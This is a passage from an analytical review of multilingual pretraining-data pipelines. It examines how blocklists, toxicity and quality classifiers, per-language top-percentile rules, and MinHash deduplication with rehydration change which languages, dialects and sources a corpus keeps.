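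Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text, probably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. In a long discussion thread, a listed word in one parent's remark about sex education could get everyone else's posts removed too.

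The list removed pages about medicine, science, law and politics as well as pornography. When researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages. Of the identity terms tested, mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest association with deletion, ahead of race and ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but it also removed legitimate writing about gay people, including some pages that discussed same-sex marriage.

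The audit also estimated each page's dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. The exact rates are doubtful because a model trained on tweets may mistake slang or explicit writing for a dialect, but the gap is very large. The finished corpus was 97.8% White-aligned English and only 0.07% African American English. These figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.1% of the corpus before the blocklist. Its near-absence must therefore have other causes as well, such as what the crawl collected, the earlier filters or the dialect model.

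Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists altogether. They noted that whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it, as with reclaimed slurs, and that people can be hateful without using any listed word. They also warned that many of their results might not apply to other languages.

By then, Xue and colleagues had already applied the bad-word filter to multiple languages in mC4, using lists from the same public repository. Volunteers had contributed the words in other languages, so the quality of each list depends on who contributed. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges lists from around the web, has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, still fewer than the 101 languages in mC4. Its maintainers note that the original is no longer maintained and that their own lists still need review by native speakers. The filter could remove a great deal of text in a language with a long,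 careless list, while removing nothing in a language without one.

Grammar makes the effect more uneven. A list of dictionary forms will miss many uses of the listed words in Turkish or Finnish, where nouns take dozens of endings, but will catch nearly all uses in a language with little inflection. Two lists of words with the same meanings could therefore remove very different shares of text.

### Toxicity classifiers in nine languages

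Newer pipelines often replace the word list with a classifier that scores the whole page. *Apertus* (2025), a technical report on an open Swiss model, describes this approach in a corpus of 1,811 languages. The developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine of them: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

The training examples came mainly from a collection scored for five kinds of harm: racial or origin-based bias, gender or sexuality bias, religious bias, disability bias, and violence or abuse. The developers counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of the five, so a mildly prejudiced remark fell in the same category as a call to violence. For Chinese, they added comments labelled for sexual toxicity. An existing multilingual model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network for each language learned to separate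 toxic texts from the rest. The developers then removed the 5% of pages in each language that the networks scored as most toxic.

Removing the 5% of pages that score as most toxic in each language affects languages unevenly, because they differ in how much toxic text they have. If 1% of Dutch pages were toxic, at least four fifths of the removed pages would be harmless. If 10% of Polish pages were toxic, at least half of the toxic ones would stay in. *Apertus* reports how the toxicity scores are distributed in each language, but not which kinds of site the removed pages came from.

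Outside the nine languages, the model learned from much less filtered text. Russian, the largest language in FineWeb2, has no toxicity classifier, and neither do Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The developers applied no quality or toxicity filter beyond the 20 languages with the most data, though FineWeb2 had already filtered the smaller languages with its own rules and a list of adult websites. To keep the languages in proportion, the developers used a random third of the smaller languages' pages in the early stages of training and a random tenth later. Random sampling roughly preserves the mix of sources, whereas the developers used a quality classifier to select pages in the 20 larger languages.

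The same pipeline also removed all text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025. This rule removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If news publishers opt out more often than churches or hobbyists do, the rule changes the mix of sources, probably more in English.

### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of whom such filters affect. The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, picked out sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin, and ran seven systems on them.

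Four of the systems filter pretraining data. The Shutterstock list and a list of slurs derived from Hatebase are word lists. The other two are classifiers, one from Dolma, an open English corpus, and the other HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The remaining three systems, Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, are guardrails, which check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use and have no effect on what it learned in pretraining. The table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

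| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 66.9 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 18.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 |

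Stranisci and colleagues conclude that both filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. For the guardrails, the table supports this for transgender people and women, but two of the three guardrails flagged non-binary people less often than men. For the filters, almost all the evidence comes from the Shutterstock list. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and the gaps for Dolma and HateBERT are small.

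According to the description of the method, the rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they also don't show what share of all sentences about a group a filter would remove. This can make a filter appear to treat two groups differently when it doesn't. For example, a word list might flag 50 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, while the other filters flag a further 50 about the first group and 15 about the second. The word list's rate would then be 50% for the first group and 77% for the second. The published numbers also don't fully match the description. For cisgender people, the four filters' rates add up to 77%, but they should add up to at least 100% if every sentence had a flag.

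The most striking regional result is for Central America, where the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention the region or its people, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. The appendix doesn't give the number of sentences behind these percentages, but all the regions together had 9,975, and a region needed only 50 to be included. Rates so close to 100% could come from a batch of similar pages, such as sex adverts, and the confidence intervals treat sentences from the same page as independent. These figures are too unreliable to support a general claim about how filters treat Central Americans.

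Two linguistics students, working as interns, then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. The next most common reason was that it expressed a political viewpoint. The students agreed 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

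The 88.5% figure is good evidence that people and filters disagree, but it isn't an estimate of how much of a real corpus filters wrongly remove. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be borderline cases. The students also judged single sentences, while C4's list removed whole pages, and an acceptable sentence can come from a page that few people would want in a training corpus. Stranisci and colleagues treat the exercise as a first pass because two readers can't represent how different cultures judge harm.

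### The case for filtering, and the evidence outside English

A corpus full of abuse and pornography makes a base model more likely to produce both. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work that found toxicity filtering reduces unsafe output but lowers benchmark scores somewhat. Their own audit also found filters that were too lenient. MD-Judge flagged toxic or demeaning content in 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters, and the students wanted some unflagged sentences removed, including adverts that sexualised women by race.

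If developers remove abusive text in German but leave it in Hausa, the model may learn harsher attitudes in Hausa for reasons that have nothing to do with Hausa speakers. But careless filtering in Hausa could do as much damage by also removing people's accounts of abuse. Which effect is larger depends on how often the filter is wrong in each language.

That error rate has hardly been measured outside English. Stranisci and colleagues leave other languages to future work, and *Cabrita* counts the pages that break each rule without checking whether they should be removed. The closest measurement is the audit of FineWeb2's language word lists, which wrongly removed 11% of genuine pages in Moroccan Arabic, about 5% in Gilaki and 2% in Bavarian. Those lists test for language, not offensiveness, but they show that the same method can have an error rate about five times as high in one language as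 in another. A similar check of offensive-word lists wouldn't need a new crawl, because FineWeb2's developers have also released the unfiltered corpus. Native speakers could run a blocklist over it and read a sample of the pages it removes.

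## Whose idea of quality do learned classifiers apply?

Rules and word lists remove broken pages and obvious junk. In languages with a lot of online text, they still leave more than a developer wants to train on, so the developer uses a quality classifier to pick the best pages. The classifier learns what "best" means from examples, which can be texts chosen as good or ordinary pages with ratings. Most of these examples come from encyclopedias, exams and language models, and many were originally in English.

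### Resemblance to Wikipedia and the news

The earliest filters of this kind measured how closely a page resembled a trusted collection of text. CCNet, a 2019 pipeline whose methods several later multilingual corpora adopted, used Wikipedia. It trained a small language model on each language's Wikipedia and then calculated that model's perplexity on every crawled page:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(i))

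Here N is the number of words on the page, and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to word i before seeing it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Encyclopedic prose gets a low perplexity, while an accurate and funny blog post can get a high one because its words are harder to predict from Wikipedia.

OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3 was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School papers are all the same kind of publication, and census data show how wealthy, urban and educated each school's area is.

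Papers from larger schools in urban, educated and expensive areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect. A doubling of house prices went with one extra point (out of 100) on the average score, as did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up. By the study's estimates, the paper of a 2,000-pupil school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than that of a 500-pupil school in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000.

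Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, while those using words like "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so the social gap may exist partly because some schools' papers print more political articles.

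The scores were a poor guide to other kinds of quality. News outlets with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues also found that teenagers' writing scored higher in counties that leaned Democratic. This is the closest this research comes to linking a quality score with a political position, but it is a raw correlation, and a county's vote is weak evidence of what its teenagers write.

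### Usefulness for teaching

FineWeb-Edu's developers used ratings instead of a trusted collection. They had a language model, Llama-3-70B, rate about 450,000 English web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict its ratings and kept the pages with a predicted score of at least 3. Many developers copied the method because of its results. Messmer and colleagues note that a model trained on 38 billion tokens chosen this way did about as well as one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens.

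Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) reprint the rating prompt in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, adding only the name of the page's language. Pages are scored on whether they would be useful for teaching schoolchildren. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, a third for introducing concepts relevant to school curricula, and a fourth for closely resembling a textbook chapter. The prompt does not specify whose curricula. The Bosnian thread about religion in schools would probably get one or two points, since it mixes information with argument and follows no clear order. A ministry's page explaining the same policy could easily get three.

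In one of their examples, a language model using this prompt gave 3 points to a Danish page about a flowering shrub. The page appears to be a machine translation of an American gardening article. It contains a stray piece of web code in place of the apostrophe in an English possessive, and the model's comment mentions the page's US planting zones. A page in Danish can therefore score well while containing almost nothing from Denmark.

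"Educational" is also broader than it sounds. In Wettig and colleagues' English data, the filter favoured pages on religion as well as encyclopedia-style articles. It is hard to predict from the prompt alone how such a filter will change the mix of sources in another language.

### Exam questions in 20 languages

For FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2, Messmer and colleagues went back to examples of good text. They collected up to 80,000 examples per language from five datasets:

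- the Aya Collection, a huge set of prompts and answers with no guarantee of quality
- the Aya Dataset, a smaller set by human writers
- OpenAssistant-2, a set of chatbot conversations
- MMLU, an English multiple-choice test that professional translators had put into 14 languages
- INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries, including questions on regional knowledge.

An equal number of random FineWeb2 pages served as the bad examples. A multilingual model converted only the first 512 tokens of each page into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A small neural network then learned to tell the two groups apart using these embeddings, as with the toxicity classifiers in *Apertus*. In a sample of English pages, a short encyclopedia entry on a county in Iran scored highest and an advert for personalised wedding gifts scored lowest.

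INCLUDE, the only one of the five sets built from local exams, made the worst classifier when used alone. Models trained on the text it selected ranked below models trained on unfiltered text. Messmer and colleagues suspect that INCLUDE is too small and specialised, since its German part is mostly driving-licence questions. The Aya Collection did best on its own, and all five sets together did better still. Local material is therefore not automatically a good standard, but a developer who chooses examples by benchmark score can easily end up relying on generic instruction text.

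Separate classifiers were meant to keep biases in one language from affecting another, but later results suggest that they learned much the same thing. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the French classifier's, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models trained on the two selections scored 41.5% and 40.9% on French benchmarks, compared with 39.5% without filtering. The gap between the first two is too small to matter, because retraining a classifier with a different random seed shifted the French average by 0.8 points.

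Quality may be universal across languages. Turki and colleagues start from the hypothesis that it is "a measurable density of information and logical coherence" rather than a subjective preference. They also raise the possibility that the example sets share a format in every language, and that the classifiers learned to recognise Wikipedia's layout and the templates of instruction data. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, French pages had to meet a standard that a classifier could learn without any French examples.

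The choice of bad examples matters too. Turki and colleagues assume that random web pages are mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise, so chatty personal essays fall in the same class as broken menus. They also tried a stricter version, using as bad examples pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which are fluent but have little information or educational value. The French average rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, about as much as a change of random seed can produce. If the improvement is real, it comes from teaching the classifier to reject competent everyday writing, in which people tend to argue about politics, family and religion.

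### English ratings in 35 languages

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, present a method called JQL that combines human ratings, language models and multilingual embeddings. Fifteen people with backgrounds in computing, physics, mathematics and English studies rated 511 English web pages, using FineWeb-Edu's prompt as their instructions. Each page got three ratings. The researchers held a training session beforehand because some raters in a pilot without training had misunderstood the task. They then used software to translate the pages into 35 European languages and assumed that each page's rating still held.

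The researchers used these translations to test language models as judges. They chose Gemma, Mistral and Llama, the three whose rankings agreed best with the human ones. These models rated up to 500,000 real web pages in each language, and the researchers then trained small classifiers to predict the ratings from embeddings. On average, the classifiers matched the human rankings slightly better than the large models had. They were noticeably weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model had seen little text in those languages.

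The three classifiers ranked pages in a similar order, but Gemma's scores were the highest on average and Llama's the lowest, so a cutoff of 3 would keep different amounts of text depending on the classifier. Ali and colleagues therefore used percentiles. The stricter version of their filter kept only pages that scored above the 70th percentile with all three classifiers. It kept about 16% fewer tokens than FineWeb2's rules and raised average benchmark results by 6.7%. A looser version, at the 60th percentile, kept 5% more tokens than the rules did and still improved the results by 4.3%.

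JQL is thus less wasteful than a fixed set of rules, and it works on languages it wasn't trained on, including Thai and Arabic. The human check used only translated English pages, though, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. The language models could rate a page written for Irish speakers about land disputes in Connemara, but no Irish reader checked any such rating. The test shows that the software applies the same scale in 35 languages, but not whether Irish teachers would choose that scale.

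### From English scores to 100 languages

The method of Sabolčec and colleagues goes furthest in reusing an English standard. They took a random 0.1% of FineWeb2's pages in its 100 largest languages and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, translate them into English, with instructions to keep the style and even the typos. This produced about 5 million translations. Two English classifiers scored them: FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, which looks for text resembling instruction data. Finally, a small network learned to predict the scores from embeddings of the original pages. In training, it minimised the average of

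| g(e(x)) − s(T(x)) |

where x is the original page, T(x) its English translation, s the English classifier's score, e(x) the embedding of the original, and g the new network. (For DCLM, the score is first converted to another scale.) The training set also included about a million English pages, for which no translation was necessary. The finished network needs no translation at all, so it can score a whole crawl cheaply. The developers keep the top 10% of pages in each language.

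In the formula, g's standard of quality comes from s. If s gives low scores to personal stories, g learns to give low scores to personal stories in Turkish. Translation can add its own errors. For example, it can turn dialect into standard English, which hides a feature that a Turkish reader would notice at once.

Filtering with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier improves scores on ordinary benchmarks. Models with a billion parameters, trained on English and 20 other languages, averaged 41.4% with data filtered this way and 38.5% with unfiltered FineWeb and FineWeb2. The main comparison, a multilingual classifier that Turki and colleagues had trained, gave 41.2%.

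Sabolčec and colleagues then asked whether the adaptation introduces regional or cultural bias. They compared three classifiers: Turki and colleagues' classifier, their own adapted version of FineWeb-Edu, and a version trained only on English pages, which relied on the embeddings for every other language. For their first test, they trained separate billion-parameter models in four languages and evaluated them on INCLUDE. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

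| Classifier used to select text | Chinese | Japanese | French | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turki and colleagues | 35.8 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapted, all languages | 33.6 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Adapted, English only | 35.4 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 35.3 |

The second test used the easier part of CulturalBench, a set of questions about everyday culture in different countries. Because small models gave erratic results on it, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. For each classifier, they gave a copy of this model a final phase of training on 63 billion tokens selected by that classifier.

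| Classifier used to select text | China | Japan | France | Brazil | Average, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the final phase) | 49.2 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 40.0 | 57.6 |
| Turki and colleagues | 54.2 | 79.2 | 64.3 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Adapted, all languages | 57.6 | 71.7 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 61.6 |
| Adapted, English only | 52.5 | 73.6 | 57.1 | 36.0 | 59.3 |

The paper concludes that adaptation adds no regional or cultural bias, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". The averages support a narrower claim, that using translated English scores did not reduce the models' cultural knowledge more than using examples in each language did. The English-only version scored 0.593 out of 1, against 0.616 for the full version, which hints that a classifier needs to see other languages in training to select well in them. The English-only version still did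 better than the model before the final phase.

The country results are too noisy to add much. The French percentages are consistent with a test of 14 questions, in which case the gap between 64.3% and 57.1% is one answer. Brazil's are consistent with 25 questions, and the gap is also one answer. Japan's are consistent with 53, so the adapted classifier's apparent loss of 7.5 points would be four answers. The final phase was also less than 1% of the model's total training, so even a badly skewed selection of data might have changed little.

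The choice of comparison is a more serious problem. Sabolčec and colleagues call the classifier of Turki and colleagues a native multilingual baseline, but that classifier's examples of good text included translated MMLU questions and generic instruction data. They also contained the INCLUDE benchmark itself, which may have helped the baseline on the first test. If both classifiers remove the same local writing, the two models will do equally well and the test won't detect the loss. A final phase on unfiltered text would have helped to reveal a shared loss, but the CulturalBench comparison doesn't have one.

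Both benchmarks also measure knowledge. A model might answer every question about Japanese funerals correctly and still give advice about death that few Japanese people would recognise. Nobody in these experiments asked the models about abortion, the duties of children or the role of religion in the state, so the results can't show whether a classifier changed the positions a model favours in any language.

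The remaining assumption is that the English classifier is unbiased. Sabolčec and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu's prompt as culturally neutral, and it names no country or viewpoint. But Wettig and colleagues' results show that it still produces strong preferences for some kinds of page over others. The finding about school newspapers is another reason to test the assumption, although it concerned a different filter and may not apply to FineWeb-Edu.

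They also compared the adapted classifier's scores with ratings from three large language models in less common languages. The scores correlated with all three models' ratings in most of these languages. The exceptions were one model's ratings in Asháninka, from Peru, and another's in Hote, from Papua New Guinea. All three models used the FineWeb-Edu prompt, so the agreement means that the English standard was transferred accurately, but it doesn't show whether that standard suits a language such as Asháninka.

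### What the same scale keeps in Romanian

Few studies have looked at which topics quality classifiers keep in languages other than English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) applies FineWeb-Edu's scale to the Romanian part of FineWeb2 and compares the topics with those of English web text, before and after filtering.

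They began with 100 reference pages. Half were Romanian pages that a computer science student rated by hand. The other half were translated from English and kept their scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The researchers then tested language models against these references. The model they chose, Gemma-3-12B, typically differed from the reference score by about one point on the five-point scale. The language of the instructions made a large difference to some models. Llama-3.3-70B's typical error, for example, rose from 1.0 points to 1.5 when the instructions were in Romanian. Gemma rated over a million Romanian pages, and a smaller classifier learned to predict those ratings and each page's topic.

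Before filtering, the Romanian collection had larger shares of pages on finance, health and politics than the English one, and smaller shares on software, education and jobs. After filtering, it had a much smaller share on science, mathematics and technology than the English collection, and larger shares on finance and food. Pages on food and dining had made up similar shares of the two collections before filtering, but the filter raised their share in Romanian and lowered it in English.

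The same written scale had opposite effects on recipes in the two languages, and the study doesn't establish why. Romanian recipe pages may contain more explanation than English ones. Gemma may give recipes higher scores than Llama-3-70B, which rated the English pages. The difference could also come from the topic labels, which the researchers produced with different software in each language. Scoring English translations of the Romanian recipes with the original FineWeb-Edu classifier would help separate these possibilities.

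The mechanism would work the same way for pages on religion or family life, which probably affect people's politics more than recipes do. An error in the ratings could have a large effect because so many pages have similar scores. Negoiță and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 3.5, about 3.9 million of them. A minimum of 3 would have kept 7.3 million, and a minimum of 4 only 1.0 million. Random errors tend to cancel out when a classifier learns from a million ratings, but a consistent half-point penalty on one kind of page would remove a large share of those pages.

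Filtering improved the model's Romanian benchmark results, and this filter did better than JQL's at a similar corpus size. The benchmarks were Romanian translations of MMLU and two other English tests, so they could not detect a loss of local writing.

### Keeping the top 10% in every language

A top-10% rule has the same weakness as removing the most toxic 5% of pages: its effect depends on how much of that kind of text a language has to begin with. If a classifier ranks pages perfectly, then

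educational share of the kept pages = min(1, s ÷ r)

where s is the share of a language's pages that are educational and r is the share that the rule keeps. Three invented languages show the consequences of r = 10%.

| Educational pages in the crawl | Educational share of the kept pages | Educational pages thrown away | Share a fixed cutoff would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | Half | 20% |
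| 10% | 100% | None | 10% |
| 2% | 20% | None | 2% |

In the first language, the filter excludes all opinion columns and half of the textbook material. In the third, four fifths of the corpus is whatever scores next best after textbooks, which might be news, official notices or sermons. The models then learn the two languages from very different sources, even though the developer treated both the same way. A fixed cutoff would select the same kind of page in both languages but leave the third with a tenth as much text as the first, and the developer would have to repeat that text in training or accept a weaker model.

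Sabolčec and colleagues found that their classifier gives lower scores overall in languages it was not trained on, although it can still tell encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages. A fixed cutoff would therefore exclude some pages in these languages just because of this gap in training. Ranking pages within each language avoids this, but it also hides any real differences in how much high-quality text each language has.

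In their main experiments, Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of Chinese, German and French pages but 56% of Arabic and 65% of Danish, so that each language would have about 70 billion tokens. The corpus they released keeps 10% of pages in each of its 20 languages, which leaves 55 million pages in Russian and 4 million in Vietnamese. They tested the Arabic and Danish filters only at the looser 56% and 65% settings.

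Turki and colleagues later tried other percentages with their multilingual classifier. In French, keeping 15% instead of 10% raised the average benchmark score from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Spanish, the gain was only 0.4 points. In Arabic, keeping 56% gave 37.6%, compared with 37.0% at 10% and 37.1% at 20%. The 10% and 20% filters left so little Arabic text that the researchers repeated it ten and five times, respectively, which may explain the lower scores. They recommend tuning the percentage separately for each language. All of this tuning uses benchmark scores. Messmer and colleagues, who call data curation a political process, left the fairness of their corpus for others to examine.

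The widest gap may be between languages that have a quality classifier and those that don't. FineWeb2-HQ covers 20 languages. When Sabolčec and colleagues used it as a baseline for models in all available languages, they had to take the other languages from FineWeb2, which filters pages by rules. A model trained on that mixture learns French from the tenth of pages that most resemble exam questions and instruction data, but Swahili from every page that passed the rules, including any personal or argumentative writing.

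## How does deduplication change what a corpus repeats?

Filters and quality classifiers select the pages in a training corpus, and deduplication and rehydration determine how many times each one appears. Models tend to memorise repeated text, so a sermon that appears fifty times in training probably has more influence than one that appears once.

Text repeats on the web for several reasons. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open language model, mentions templates that appear on millions of pages, popular articles that other sites repost, and pages that Common Crawl collects again in later crawls. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 1.8 million copies of a notice about registering to log in in OSCAR, an older web corpus. Even the Bosnian thread about religion in schools could appear many times in a corpus that pools several crawls, if it stayed online for five years.

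### How MinHash finds near-copies

Comparing every pair of pages in a corpus of a billion would take about 500 quadrillion comparisons. Most developers instead use MinHash, which gives each page a short signature and compares only parts of the signatures.

The software breaks a page into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams. "Parents want schools to teach religion" contains two, one starting with "Parents" and one with "want". The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two pages combined.

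A hash function then turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that 5-gram. The software keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number if the 5-gram that produced it is on both pages, which happens with probability s. FineWeb2 repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides each page's 112 numbers into 14 buckets of 8. Two pages match if all eight numbers in at least one bucket are the same for both.

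The probability that all eight numbers in a bucket agree is s^8. The probability that this fails in every bucket is (1 − s^8)^14, so

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 buckets of 20. The same reasoning gives these probabilities for the two designs:

| Similarity of two pages | Match with FineWeb2's settings | Match with RefinedWeb's settings |
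|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's deduplication cut-off is sharper than FineWeb's but needs far more computing. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) accepted more uncertainty near the cut-off to save computing and storage. FineWeb2 inherited its settings from the English FineWeb corpus.

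Matches also chain together, so if pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The software then keeps one page per cluster at random. When forty newspapers edit the same agency story, the software may keep any of their versions, with whatever slant the editor gave it.

### Edits and word boundaries

A few small edits can lower the similarity sharply. A page of 204 words has 200 5-grams. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 195 out of 205, a similarity of 0.95. Changing ten well-spaced words leaves 150 shared out of 250, which lowers the similarity to 0.6 and the chance of a match to only 21%, although 19 in 20 words are the same.

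The result therefore depends on what counts as a word. Suppose a language with longer words, such as Turkish, needs only 104 of them for the same story. If ten edits again change one word each, the two versions share 50 of their 150 distinct 5-grams, and the chance of a match falls to 0.2%. Splitting Thai at its spaces would make the problem worse, because Thai puts spaces between phrases rather than words.

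Penedo and colleagues use the same word splitters for deduplication in FineWeb2 as for its filters, including those borrowed from related languages. If a language has no suitable relative and its script is neither Latin nor Cyrillic, it gets the splitter of the best-resourced language in that script. Penedo and colleagues don't report how often a near-copy goes undetected in each language. The length of the word runs also affects which near-copies are detected. Deduplication for *K2-V2* (2025), an open model with 70 billion parameters, used runs of 13 words, so each changed word altered up to 13 runs instead of five.

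### One crawl at a time, or all of them together

For the English FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 crawls against one another, from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens in total. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of the deduplicated text did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

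The researchers looked for the reason in a crawl from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept from that crawl, and another on 171 billion tokens that it had removed, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Deduplication had kept only the newest copy of each page, so good pages that stayed online for years disappeared from the older crawls, leaving pages that never appeared again.

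Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave a much better model. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning clusters of fewer than about 100 copies, roughly the number of crawls, can do harm. They also tried lighter ways of removing duplicates across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address, but all of them made the model worse. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), many developers now leave deduplication incomplete on purpose, because how often a document appears is useful information.

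Deduplicating each crawl separately also weights pages by how many crawls they appear in. A page that appears in 50 crawls can enter the corpus 50 times. Ministries, churches and newspaper archives probably keep their pages online longer than bloggers do, so this weighting would favour institutions. Penedo and colleagues compared benchmark scores but did not check which kinds of site it favoured.

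Without deduplication, the crawler's schedule would strongly affect the mix of sources. The Portuguese web archive behind *Fine PT-PT Web* visits some news sites every day and most other sites once a quarter. Deduplication within each of its 71 collections cut the corpus from 731 million documents to 148 million. A quality classifier and a further round of deduplication across collections left 24.6 million. The collections of daily crawls supply 9% of the final text.

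### Rehydration in FineWeb2

In FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues went back to deduplicating across all crawls, separately for each language, but recorded the size of every cluster so that they could repeat some pages later. They trained models on 350 billion tokens and published scores for each step in six languages:

| Language | Score before deduplication | Score after deduplication | Later gain from rehydration |
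|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7% | 22.1% | 1.0 points |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 20.9% | 1.8 points |
| French | 18.3% | 18.0% | 1.7 points |
| Russian | 18.6% | 20.1% | 1.1 points |
| Thai | 11.1% | 11.0% | 1.2 points |
| Turkish | 18.2% | 19.3% | 1.4 points |

Deduplication helped some languages much more than others, and Penedo and colleagues found no clear link with how much text a language has. French and Russian both have plenty of text, yet Russian gained 1.5 points and French lost 0.3. Thai also lost ground, though both losses are small enough to be noise. Within the French average, general knowledge fell from 7.4% to 6.2% while language understanding rose from 26.8% to 29.7%. Rehydration improved the average score in all six languages.

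*K2-V2* adopted an earlier version of rehydration, which used fixed weights. It repeated a page 3 times if it had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times if it had up to 100, 8 times if it had up to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. But it also found that clusters of 1,000 or more copies usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other templates. Repeating these the most was an error, but it had little effect because clusters that large supplied less than 0.01% of the training mix.

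Penedo and colleagues objected that the most copied pages are generally worse, and that fixed weights don't suit corpora of different sizes. Their alternative uses the heuristic filters as a guide. For each cluster size, they calculate the share of pages that the filters removed. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, and any size with a rate above the language's overall rate gets a weight of 1. They interpolate between these two points. With a straight line, the formula would be

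weight = 1 + 9 × (G − r) ÷ (G − m)

where G is the overall removal rate, r is the rate for that cluster size and m is the lowest rate for any size. If the filters remove 60% of pages overall, 40% at the best cluster size and 50% of pages with three copies, then a page with three copies gets a weight of 5.5.

In French, a graph of removal rates against cluster size is U-shaped. The filters remove many of the pages with no copies and many of those with the most copies, but fewer of those in between. Most of the languages the researchers checked have a similar curve, but it shifts with the size of the corpus. A language with fewer websites has fewer places to repost an article, so ten copies might be ordinary in French but exceptional in Icelandic.

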